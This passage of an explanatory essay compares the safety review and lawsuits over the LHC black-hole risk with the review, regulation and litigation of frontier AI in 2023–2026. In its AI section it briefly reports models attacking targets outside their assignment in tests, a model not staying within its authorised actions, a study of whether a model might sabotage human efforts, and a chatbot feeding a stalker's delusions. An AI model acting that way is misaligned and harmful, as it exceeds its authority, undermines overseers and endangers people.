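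*Faulty scientific work* covers ordinary mistakes. The judge would ask how many assumptions and calculations the argument needs, and where its data came from. Giddings and Mangano had cited eight white dwarfs, and their data for five of them came from a single 2007 paper. Johnson doubted that the astronomers had imagined anyone using their measurements to decide whether the Earth was safe. If they had known, they might have checked them more carefully. He also noted that the model let black holes absorb protons and neutrons but not electrons, though this probably matters little because electrons make up less than a thousandth of the mass of ordinary matter.

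The white dwarfs show what this line of inquiry can add. Johnson's 2017 chapter reports that Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that, if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that one suitable white dwarf would have survived was below 10<sup>−40</sup>. A single surviving star is therefore almost conclusive evidence against the danger, if astronomers have described the star correctly. The chance that they have not is much larger than 10<sup>−40</sup>, so a judge would learn more by asking about the telescope data than about the calculation.

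In a 2007 test during the LHC's construction, one of the collider's magnet units burst because its designers at Fermilab had overlooked what the laboratory's director called a "very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the error. The failure shows that repeated checking by experts can miss something elementary, though it has no bearing on black holes.

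### Groupthink and careers

*Credulity and neglect* concerns whether honest people might have talked themselves into a comfortable answer. Johnson used the psychologist Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, in which the wish to agree stops a group from examining the alternatives closely. Janis thought it most likely in a close-knit group that is cut off from outsiders and whose leaders already favour one decision. Johnson believed CERN fitted this description, since the LHC had taken over most of its programme.

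His best example comes from an earlier search for free quarks, which would carry a fraction of an electron's charge. The researchers' calculations matched the expected fractions very well. When they repeated the analysis with a random shift added to the data and removed the shift only at the end, the match disappeared. They had apparently unknowingly biased the first analysis towards the answer they expected.

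There is less direct evidence about CERN. At a talk there in August 2008, Ellis asked anyone who believed that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then reminded the audience that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome, but it may have been a joke. More tellingly, the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero thanked several colleagues in his critical article on RHIC without naming them, because he did not want to associate them with the idea that the machine might be dangerous. Johnson proposed that a court compel documents and testimony, which would provide better evidence than anecdotes.

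*Bias and influence* concerns what the assessors stand to gain. Johnson imagined a drug company that put a medicine on sale after a safety review by five employees, who relied on work by one of the five and a scientist who was about to visit the company. He thought this would be a huge scandal.

Defenders of the LHC replied that physicists love their children too. Johnson's answer was that nobody suspected them of wanting to destroy the Earth, but they might accept a higher risk than other people because they gain so much more from the experiment. He cited the Brookhaven committee's "comfortable margin of error", which referred to a limit of about one in 10,000. (In 2009 he gave it as one in 5,000, repeating Kent's slip.)

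He also considered a physicist who privately thinks the danger is much larger, perhaps one in twenty, and described how each choice would affect that physicist's reputation.

| What the doubter does | If the LHC is harmless | If the LHC is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks out, but the LHC runs | Becomes a laughing-stock | Is right, but not for long |
| Speaks out and stops the LHC | Takes the blame for ruining a great opportunity | Takes the same blame, since nobody can prove the danger |
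| Supports the LHC | Shares in a triumph | Suffers a brief embarrassment |

In the table, the only good outcome comes from supporting an LHC that is harmless. But the table omits the main benefit of stopping a dangerous collider, the doubter's own survival. If the risk were one in twenty, most people would surely put survival before their careers. The argument is more convincing for a risk of one in a million, which a physicist could easily decide not to mention.

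Johnson described his first assessment along these four lines as "unpromising for CERN". He still thought disaster very unlikely, and left open whether a court should stop the collider.

### Saying zero

Johnson's 2017 chapter described how physicists had kept numbers out of the debate. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief science officer, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that the laboratory instructed its officials to say the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million. Ellis contacted Rees, who gave him a statement saying that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Ellis told colleagues that Rees had "gone over to the not-talking-about-probability mode".

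This is the clearest evidence that CERN's denial of any risk was partly a decision about wording. A laboratory that admits to a very small probability has to explain why it is small enough and who agreed to it. Engelen's reason for the wording was that the public might take "very small" to mean that something could happen. Quantum mechanics, for example, gives a pen some chance of falling through a table, but this never happens. Johnson replied that everything carries such a chance, whereas the critics had described a particular way this machine might cause harm.

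He also suggested comparing what experts say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent", but in the same book she warned that financial experts had ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest. The comparison is a little unfair, because financial crises happen regularly. Randall noticed the tension herself and admitted she did not quite know how to resolve it.

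### Agencies that judge themselves

CERN is unusual in being immune from most lawsuits, but Johnson found a similar gap in ordinary American law. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that government agencies decide whether their own experiments are acceptably risky, even when an experiment might kill millions. A drug company has to persuade a regulator, whereas at RHIC the Department of Energy owned the laboratory, paid for the research and decided whether it was safe.

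Courts have added to the problem by deferring to agencies. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric*, a 1983 case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court wrote that judges should be at their "most deferential" on questions at the frontiers of science. The legal scholar Elliott (2021) objects that the Court did not need this rule to decide the case, and that no court has explained how the rule differs from the deference agencies already receive. In 1980, the Court had applied the ordinary standard to the same kind of question. The rule is hardest to justify in the cases that most concern Johnson, because the science is least certain when an agency runs an experiment, and the agency has an interest in the result.

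Judge Gillmor and the German constitutional judges had wanted politicians to decide such matters. In a 2021 article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, Johnson replied that politics is badly suited to unlikely catastrophes, because voters underrate them and do not get involved. He also argued that judges need not stay out of a case just because nobody can calculate the risk, since they decide most accident cases without doing so. He thought a court might fairly dismiss a claim as too improbable if the worst outcome were a single death, but not if it were the death of millions.

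Johnson adds a fifth line of inquiry, for fraud. His example is Carlo Rubbia, who later won a Nobel Prize. According to the journalist Gary Taubes, Rubbia presented invented data at a CERN seminar in the 1960s. Johnson stresses that there was not the slightest suggestion of dishonesty in the LHC safety work.

He also compared physicists' standards for different kinds of mistake. Before they announce a new particle, they require a signal so strong that chance alone would produce it less than about once in 3.5 million times. The Brookhaven committee had been comfortable with a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth. The two numbers measure different things, and the committee had theoretical reasons for confidence, but the contrast suggests that physicists had thought much harder about false discoveries than about acceptable danger.

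### Arvidsson's general test

Johnson designed his method for a judge who has to decide quickly whether to halt an experiment. In *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis at City, University of London, Christopher Arvidsson (2023) turned it into a more general test for human activities that might accidentally cause extinction. He treated the LHC dispute as a practice case that could teach lawyers something even if the true risk was zero.

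His reviewer would judge only whether the existing risk assessment is "at present, as reliable as it should be", without estimating the probability of disaster or choosing between rival theories. The reviewer would look for "deficiency factors", which have the same four names as Johnson's original lines of inquiry. Some factors concern the people and organisations that made the assessment, and others concern the possibility that they used flawed information or did not yet know enough.

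Arvidsson considered assigning the review to a court, a new international agency or an existing international organisation. The LHC's critics had failed partly because no court had power over CERN, so an international body would improve on Johnson's proposal. But the states that created such a body would have to give it that power, and CERN's members had instead granted the laboratory immunity.

Under Arvidsson's test, a finding that an assessment is unreliable would not automatically ban the activity. This makes the test easier to accept, since a laboratory could respond by improving its report. The words "at present" also suggest that a verdict could change as knowledge improves. However, someone would still have to decide whether the experiment could run in the meantime, and the test does not specify how much risk is acceptable during that period.

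### Where to find a disinterested expert

All of these reviewers would sometimes need advice from a physicist. Kent, who had found the mistakes in the RHIC reports, wanted people to agree first on an acceptable limit for the risk. Experts with no stake in the experiment would then join the debate, well before the experiment began. Agreeing on the limit first would have prevented the Brookhaven committee from deciding that the risk was comfortably low after it already had its result.

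Calogero proposed that a blue team assess the danger as objectively as possible while a red team tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Ord and his colleagues later recommended much the same. A red team is attractive because its members do not have to be neutral. They need only the skill to find mistakes and a reason to look for them, and physicists who want to prove a colleague wrong are probably more common than physicists with no connection to CERN.

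Outside review can replace a laboratory's bias with a government's, because someone still has to choose the review teams. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2025), who writes about science in American agencies generally, points out that political officials there select the outside reviewers and control the process, often without disclosing how. She adds that agency staff who expect one-sided lawsuits face further pressure to skew their work.

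### Would any experiment pass?

Johnson's critics could fairly say that he treats a virtue as a fault. CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation alone after a specialist questioned it, although nobody had shown that it was wrong. A careless laboratory might have kept the old argument. We cannot tell from the sequence of changes whether CERN was careful or had decided on the answer in advance, because both would look the same from outside. A better test is whether the authors were willing to report bad news. Giddings and Mangano did so when they published worryingly short growth times, although Ellis's remark about a "foregone conclusion" is evidence against that willingness.

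The four lines of inquiry would also count against almost any experiment at the frontier of physics, where the theory is usually new and the experts usually know one another. Johnson warned in 2009 that if judges halted everything they could not understand, frivolous objectors could manipulate them. A preliminary halt lasts until the end of the trial, which can be years away, so an opponent could do a lot of damage without winning. In 2021 Johnson wrote that his method must allow each side to win sometimes.

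Johnson thought that simple arguments leave less room for bias. By that standard, the cosmic-ray argument about vacuum decay in CERN's 2008 report should pass outside review, even though CERN employees wrote it, because it takes only a couple of steps. The report's black-hole argument would do worse because it depends on extra dimensions, growth rates, magnetic fields and a list of suitable stars.

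But Johnson acknowledged that a weak proof of safety is not evidence of danger. An opponent with an absurd theory could still complain that the rebuttal was complicated and that its authors worked for the laboratory. The German constitutional judges had warned about alarms invented to suit a single experiment, and their requirement of a coherent, independently testable account would screen out many of them. A court could apply that requirement first and turn to Johnson's questions only if the complaint survived. The complaint about pencilets would fail at once, but Plaga's might pass.

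Judges may also be worse at weighing scientists' motives than Johnson supposed. He called it the daily work of trial courts, which is true when a witness has taken money from one side. But his own evidence is often closer to gossip. Besides the laser joke, he quoted the physicist Leonard Susskind, a friend of Giddings, on Giddings's "stubborn attachment to wrongheaded ideas" in the 1990s. This may be accurate, but it would barely help a judge decide whether a white dwarf can stop a black hole. Judges could rely much more safely on the questions about data, assumptions and who appointed the assessors.

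### No takers

No government, court or laboratory appears to have adopted any of these proposals. The United States has no board of the kind Posner wanted. In 2016 Johnson described a "curious absence of legal constraints" on agencies' risky research, and in 2021 he was still trying to persuade judges to use his method. Arvidsson's thesis was unpublished when the university deposited it, and it focused on the theory of his test rather than on putting it into practice.

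Johnson's method faced the additional obstacle of standing, for which the Ninth Circuit had required a "credible threat of harm." A plaintiff would have to show standing before an American court could use the method. The method would help a judge decide whether a danger deserved to be taken seriously, but Wagner's case ended before any judge reached that question.

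## 2023–2026: who reviews and permits AI development, and the first lawsuits

The Department of Energy judged the safety of its own experiment at RHIC, as Johnson complained. Similarly, the companies that build the most capable AI models test their own models, write the reports on the dangers, compare the results with their own thresholds, and decide whether to go ahead. They need no government's permission to train or release a model.

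Some of the people who make these decisions believe that the technology could end humanity. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as Tamlyn Hunt recalled in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Nobody in charge at CERN ever signed a similar statement about the LHC.

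### The company decides

Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they concluded. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which grades how dangerous a model's abilities are. The April 2025 version has two grades, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal group advises on each case, the company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

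GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was a hard test of these rules. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not under stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing it. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities and made the public version refuse advanced requests.

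The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before the release with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29 per cent of these simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment. The institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

On the same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. So a developer's own safety review can end in a refusal, which none of CERN's did. But OpenAI alone decided which model was safe enough to release, and outsiders have little means of checking whether it applied the same standard to both.

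OpenAI's decision on Astra also differs from CERN's because OpenAI acknowledged a danger, while CERN's assessors denied that there was any to manage. OpenAI put Astra in its highest danger category and relied on safeguards to make the release acceptable. It accepted the risk that remained after those safeguards, which engineers call residual risk, on behalf of people who had no say. But this was a risk of serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI did not present it as a risk to the whole world.

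Anthropic came closer to that in 2025, in a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage human efforts. It rated the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. This is more candid than "no conceivable danger", but like CERN's wording it gives no number. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. For a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive, the first would mean eight million expected deaths and the second would mean eight.

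The thresholds don't give the probability of a disaster either, because they measure only what a model can do. That probability also depends on who uses the model, how well the safeguards work and how the model behaves when it isn't monitored.

### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A review just before release comes too late if the model can do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. In September 2026 OpenAI published a statement on safety cases before training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before training there is no finished model to test, so the argument has to rely on theory and on experience with earlier models. The developer would be in much the same position as CERN before the first beam, but without evidence like that from billions of years of cosmic rays.

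On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that access could see much more than an outsider who reads a system card. They could also give the public an early warning, which the British results on Astra did not. However, the pledges were voluntary, and their value depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish and whether anyone must wait for their verdict.

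### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

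This is the closest existing equivalent to the board that Posner proposed in 2004, since a public body can overrule the people who built the machine. But Posner wanted researchers to submit their projects for review before starting them. A company does not need the Commission's approval to train or sell a model, so the Commission would usually be trying to stop something that had already started. It is also less clear whether the Commission's powers cover a model that a company uses only internally.

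American law requires less. A California law passed in September 2025 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but leaves decisions about those risks to the developers. An Illinois law provides for audits starting in 2028. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

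The table compares these arrangements with CERN's.

| Question | CERN in 2008 | An AI developer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety report? | Five physicists whom CERN chose, at least four of them its employees | The developer's own staff |
| Who checks it? | CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, and a journal's referees for the black-hole paper | Testers whom the developer admits; in Europe, also the Commission if it chooses |
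| What does it claim? | "No conceivable danger" | The model is below a danger threshold, or safeguards make its release acceptable |
| Does it give a probability of global disaster? | No | Not as a rule |
| Who decides? | CERN, under a Council of member states | The company's leaders |
| Who can appeal? | Nobody directly, because CERN is immune; suits against governments failed | In American federal courts, someone who can show a personal and imminent injury |

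CERN had the better decision-maker, because its Council at least represented governments, while an AI company answers mainly to its board and investors. But an AI company is easier to challenge in court, since it has no treaty immunity and an American court can order it to stop. A man in Hawaii asked for such an order in 2025.

### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer and AI safety campaigner, sued OpenAI on 6 May 2025 in the federal district court in Hawaii, the court where Wagner and Sancho had tried to stop the LHC 17 years earlier. Like them, he represented himself. He had spent two years trying to persuade Hawaii's legislature to create an Office of AI Safety and adopt the precautionary principle, but his proposals failed early.

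Wagner had relied on a federal law about environmental paperwork. Hunt mostly used the ordinary law on dangerous products, which does not depend on a regulator having set a standard beforehand. He made five claims under the law of Hawaii:

- **Public nuisance:** OpenAI was unreasonably interfering with rights that the public shares.
- **Public trust:** Hawaii's constitution protects the state's natural resources, and Hunt argued that this duty extended to AI.
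- **Design defect:** the products were less safe than ordinary consumers would expect.
- **Failure to warn:** OpenAI had not given adequate warning of known risks.
- **Negligent design:** OpenAI had put commercial interests ahead of safety.

He wanted the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate "comprehensive safety measures". In his *Scientific American* article he called this a pause rather than a permanent ban. He mostly had in mind measures that OpenAI had once endorsed, such as devoting 20 per cent of its resources to safety research and following its own published plan for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

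This was a clever request, because a judge could have held OpenAI to its own promises without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But granting the request would not have settled whether the products were safe, since a company can spend a fifth of its resources on safety research without solving the problem.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). It also argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. Judge Gillmor had taken a similar view of the LHC. Hunt replied in his article that he was not comfortable leaving the matter to a president and a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI.

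### The ruling of 17 September 2025

Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) without a hearing. She found that Hunt lacked standing for several reasons. Wagner had also lost on appeal for lack of standing.

**The harm was speculative.** Otake quoted a 2013 Supreme Court decision requiring a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". She emphasised the tentative wording of the complaint, which alleged that professional jobs "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had the "potential" to make inequality worse. Each harm depended on a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities", and she also thought the harms too general to be concrete.

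Taken literally, "certainly impending" is a far stricter test than the "credible threat of harm" that the Ninth Circuit had required of Wagner. Even a 50 per cent chance of extinction would fail it. The Supreme Court has accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in other cases, which would avoid that absurd result. But neither standard accounts for the size of the harm, whereas the German constitutional test did.

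Otake found that Hunt had not shown that AI would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. The American government made a similar argument against Sancho in 2008, but the appeals court never adopted it. If other judges follow Otake on this point, it will be a serious obstacle for anyone who sues over extinction, because extinction would affect everybody.

In a 1998 case about election records, however, the Supreme Court held that a harm can be grounds for a lawsuit even if many people share it, provided that it is concrete, as death is. The harms Otake rejected were mostly economic and cultural, so she did not have to decide whether a plaintiff could sue over a danger to everyone's life.

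**Hunt's expertise did not give him standing.** He argued that his knowledge of AI safety and his years of campaigning gave him a particular stake. Otake cited earlier rulings that long concern with a subject, or skill in it, does not amount to an injury. This makes sense as a rule about who may sue, but it fits awkwardly with the German requirement that a warning reach a professional level. Someone expert enough to make a good argument about the danger still needs to show separate personal harm before an American federal court will hear it.

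**The order would not have solved the problem**, because OpenAI's competitors could have kept offering comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court in 2007 let a state challenge the government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though it was unclear how much new rules would slow global warming. Otake replied that Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge, but Hunt had no such statutory right.

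A court that asks whether the order would remove the danger can go badly wrong when a company contributes a small share of an enormous harm. Suppose four companies each add a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. Stopping one of them would leave three-quarters of the danger in place, but it would still prevent 8,000 expected deaths, as long as the others did not take over its work.

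But Hunt's request would have done little to reduce such a danger. He wanted OpenAI's products out of Hawaii, but OpenAI could have kept building more powerful models and selling them everywhere else. If one of those models had caused a worldwide catastrophe, the order he wanted would not have protected anyone in Honolulu. Otake had the power over OpenAI that the judges in Wagner's case lacked over CERN, but Hunt asked her to use it on only a small part of the company's business.

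Otake also observed that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries "certain risks". In the LHC case, the American government had denied any risk. OpenAI won at this stage anyway, so an American defendant apparently doesn't need to claim zero risk to have a case like this dismissed. A defendant would be in a weaker position in Germany, where an acknowledged route to catastrophe could oblige the state to act.

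### What was left of Hunt's case

Otake permanently dismissed the public trust claim because that duty binds the state of Hawaii, not a private company. She allowed Hunt to amend the other four claims by 8 October 2025, since he might still be able to describe a concrete and imminent injury. She did not decide OpenAI's "political question" argument, so her ruling does not bar courts from ever considering AI safety. She also did not rule on how safe OpenAI's products are.

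The case apparently continued. Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) describes an amended complaint in Honolulu and a new request to halt the use of AI in the state, which the judge ordered OpenAI to answer on 9 October. It calls the unnamed plaintiff a woman, but the court, defendant and date all fit Hunt's case. A week later, OpenAI replied that possible future harms were not an injury and that an order against it alone would not remedy them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). No appeal or ruling on the new complaint appears to have been made public.

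Hunt might have done better in a state court. The limits on standing that defeated him come from the federal constitution, and he argued that Hawaii's Supreme Court treats expertise and long involvement in a public issue as enough for standing. Otake answered that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test. If Hunt sued in a state court and OpenAI moved the case to a federal one, the federal judge would normally have to send it back for lack of standing. Hunt would still have to prove his claims in the state court, and a judge there might be just as reluctant to shut down a popular product over a harm that had not happened.

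### Catastrophe as a grievance, and danger to one person

Otake cited *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a consumer suit in the federal court in San Francisco, to support her ruling. Judge Vince Chhabria had dismissed the complaint in May 2024. He told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", though he conceded that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society" (ciplawyer.cn, 2024).

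The plaintiffs in *Cousart* mainly complained about how OpenAI had collected and used personal data. Otake described the case as a complaint about AI's risks to humanity, which makes it sound more like Hunt's than it was. Legal Newsline described what appears to be the same suit, a 117-page complaint that accused the defendants of disregarding privacy laws and also a "potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". Chhabria objected to material that had little to do with the legal claims, including more than three pages about copyright in a case that made no copyright claim. His remark is a sensible warning against padding a lawsuit with politics, but weak authority for rejecting a suit that is actually about catastrophic risk.

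A court has acted against OpenAI to protect one identifiable person. In April 2026 a woman told a state court in San Francisco that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions. She said she was in immediate danger because he had just left a mental health facility. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that within about a week of her filing, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until the judge could consider a longer order.

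Kahn also acted without certainty, on an allegation about what someone would probably do next. But the woman who sought the order could name the person who threatened her, and the order affected only one account, which OpenAI had already suspended. Someone who fears extinction from AI can't name a culprit, and the order they need would halt most of a company's business. These differences make the judges' caution understandable, but they also mean that the courts protect people best against the smallest of AI's dangers.

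### Extinction and the jury in *Musk v. OpenAI*

The danger to humanity came up again in 2026, in a lawsuit that was formally about OpenAI's nonprofit status. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, accused Altman and the company of breaking a promise to keep it one. OpenAI denied making such a promise and argued that Musk was trying to help xAI, his own AI company. A jury heard the case before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in the federal court in Oakland, California.

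Musk's lawyers wanted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, to explain the dangers of AI. On 30 April, before the jury came in, they argued with OpenAI's lawyers over how much he could say. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, reported that Gonzalez Rogers instructed both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity during the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. She added that there might be one "one day in a federal court in this country".

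NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the ruling barred Russell from describing "extinction" or "catastrophe". Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, protested that many experts considered these risks real and that it was ironic to hide them from the jury. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible".

The ruling is easy to defend on relevance. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise about its mission, which it could have done even if AI were harmless. Talk of extinction might also have frightened jurors into favouring Musk. Gonzalez Rogers herself noticed the weakness in Musk's position, since he was warning of the danger while running a company "in the exact same space".

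Her remark about credible risks is harder to assess. If NTD quoted it accurately, she was deciding which risks an expert could mention, as well as excluding a subject irrelevant to the case. Johnson thought judges would struggle with this kind of gatekeeping in a collider case, and in a trial about extinction itself the whole dispute could depend on it.

The limit was hard to keep to in practice. Russell testified on Monday 4 May as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology. He spoke of discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also told the court that the "winner take all" struggle to build the most powerful AI was threatening humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* adds that he covered misalignment,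 the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Jurors therefore heard about the mechanism behind most extinction scenarios, but not about extinction, the outcome that worries people most.

Musk also got around the limit when a lawyer asked him to define artificial general intelligence. He answered that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, and that he had "extreme concerns" about it.

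None of this affected the result, because the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The court dismissed his claims on 18 May, 2 News (2026) reported. The American government had tried the same kind of defence against Wagner. A deadline suits a broken promise much better than a danger that scientists may discover late, because the promise and the breach both have dates.

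## What the collider case implies for AI, and where the comparison fails

Gonzalez Rogers could keep extinction out of her courtroom, but people elsewhere debate it constantly, and some cite the LHC to support opposite conclusions. Some say that the collider scare was a false alarm, that the experts were right, and that demanding zero risk would have stopped valuable research. Others point out that physicists had to argue that there was no danger at all, whereas leading figures in AI put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more and continue their work.

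### The false alarm

The physicist Tony Rothman drew the first lesson from the collider dispute in 2013, before the present argument about AI. In *Apocalypse Not Now*, published by Project Syndicate, he grouped the LHC's critics with the people who had expected the world to end with the Mayan calendar. He complained that scientists had wasted time on the black-hole claims and that fighting the lawsuits had cost millions of dollars. According to Physics World, John Ellis told a conference in San Diego that his colleagues had taken months out of their research to work out how the black holes would behave.

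In *Better safe than sorry* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked the demand for certainty by insisting that the LHC start immediately and keep running until somebody proved it was safe to turn off, because aliens might visit next year and find us ridiculous for not having produced a Higgs boson. The serious point is that people can imagine inaction causing a disaster as easily as they can imagine action causing one, so no choice meets a standard of zero risk. If governments had applied that standard to the LHC, CERN would not have found the Higgs boson in 2012.

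In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, though he doesn't mention the collider. He recalls predictions that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. He also makes the good point that if we are all still here in ten years, the people who gave the 10 per cent figure can claim to have been 90 per cent right. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* adds that exaggerated fear can produce bad laws, which stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

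A list of failed predictions is only a weak reason to be sceptical of the next one. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which has a similar list, concedes that people should evaluate each prediction separately, on its own reasoning. Also, any extinction prediction with a known outcome must have failed, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

The LHC's uneventful years also prove less than Rothman assumed. Physicists have found nothing to worry about. *CERN scientists find no evidence*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that a recent search of collisions from 2016 to 2018 excluded microscopic black holes with masses below about 9 to 11.4 TeV in the models it tested. But a machine with a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying the Earth would still have a 99 per cent chance of leaving it intact. Survival is consistent with the physicists' conclusion, but it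 can't show that their reasons were good enough when they gave them. Johnson shows that their 1999 assurance about black holes was substantially mistaken.

It was CERN that insisted on the word "zero", and not all of its critics wanted zero risk. Kent wanted an agreed limit on the risk, and Plaga wanted CERN to raise the collider's energy in steps.

### The stricter standard

AI Impacts draws the opposite conclusion from this history. It collected the few limits on extinction risk that scientists had named in earlier cases and compared them with AI researchers' estimates of the risk from their own field. In one survey, the median researcher gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Every limit AI Impacts found was lower. The highest was from Aaronson, who later wrote that he might accept up to a 2 per cent chance of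 extinction from AI in return for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. That is a million times Dar and colleagues' limit for RHIC.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) sets out the principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in ten million, as a very crude ceiling on the risk from AI that threatens the species. He also thinks the burden of proof should fall more heavily on people who dismiss the danger, because a mistake on their side would do far more harm. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that established high-risk industries already work roughly this way, requiring developers to show that the risk is below an acceptable level rather than leaving critics to prove that it is too high.

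CERN took on something like that burden, although it chose who would judge its case. Its physicists even used the survival of white dwarfs as evidence to rule out a danger that most of them considered absurd, and Johnson notes that the LSAG's report purported to leave no risk at all. Reaction's *AI must be killed off before it kills us* uses the LHC and the first atomic test to argue that scientists are indifferent to risk and should never have full autonomy. The charge of indifference is hard to reconcile with nine months of work on black holes that probably don't exist.

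Leading figures in AI have not claimed to have ruled out the danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him publicly and, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei also work at companies that build AI. Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly".

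On Hubinger's figure, with about eight billion people alive,

0.10 × 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 800 million expected deaths.

Kent's figure for RHIC was 120 expected deaths over about ten years. Hubinger's figure, which covers a similar period, is nearly seven million times larger. To make several of these numbers comparable, the table uses today's population throughout, which raises Kent's 120 to 160.

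| Source of the number | Probability | Expected deaths | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, on RHIC | 2 in 100 million | 160 | The most that the evidence allows |
| Price, from air travel | 1 in 10 million | 800 | A crude limit on acceptable risk |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million | 24,000 | A limit recalled in conversation |
| Aaronson, on AI | 2 in 100 | 160 million | A limit he might accept for a huge benefit |
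| Hubinger, on AI | Over 1 in 10 | Over 800 million | A personal estimate |

### A guess against a bound

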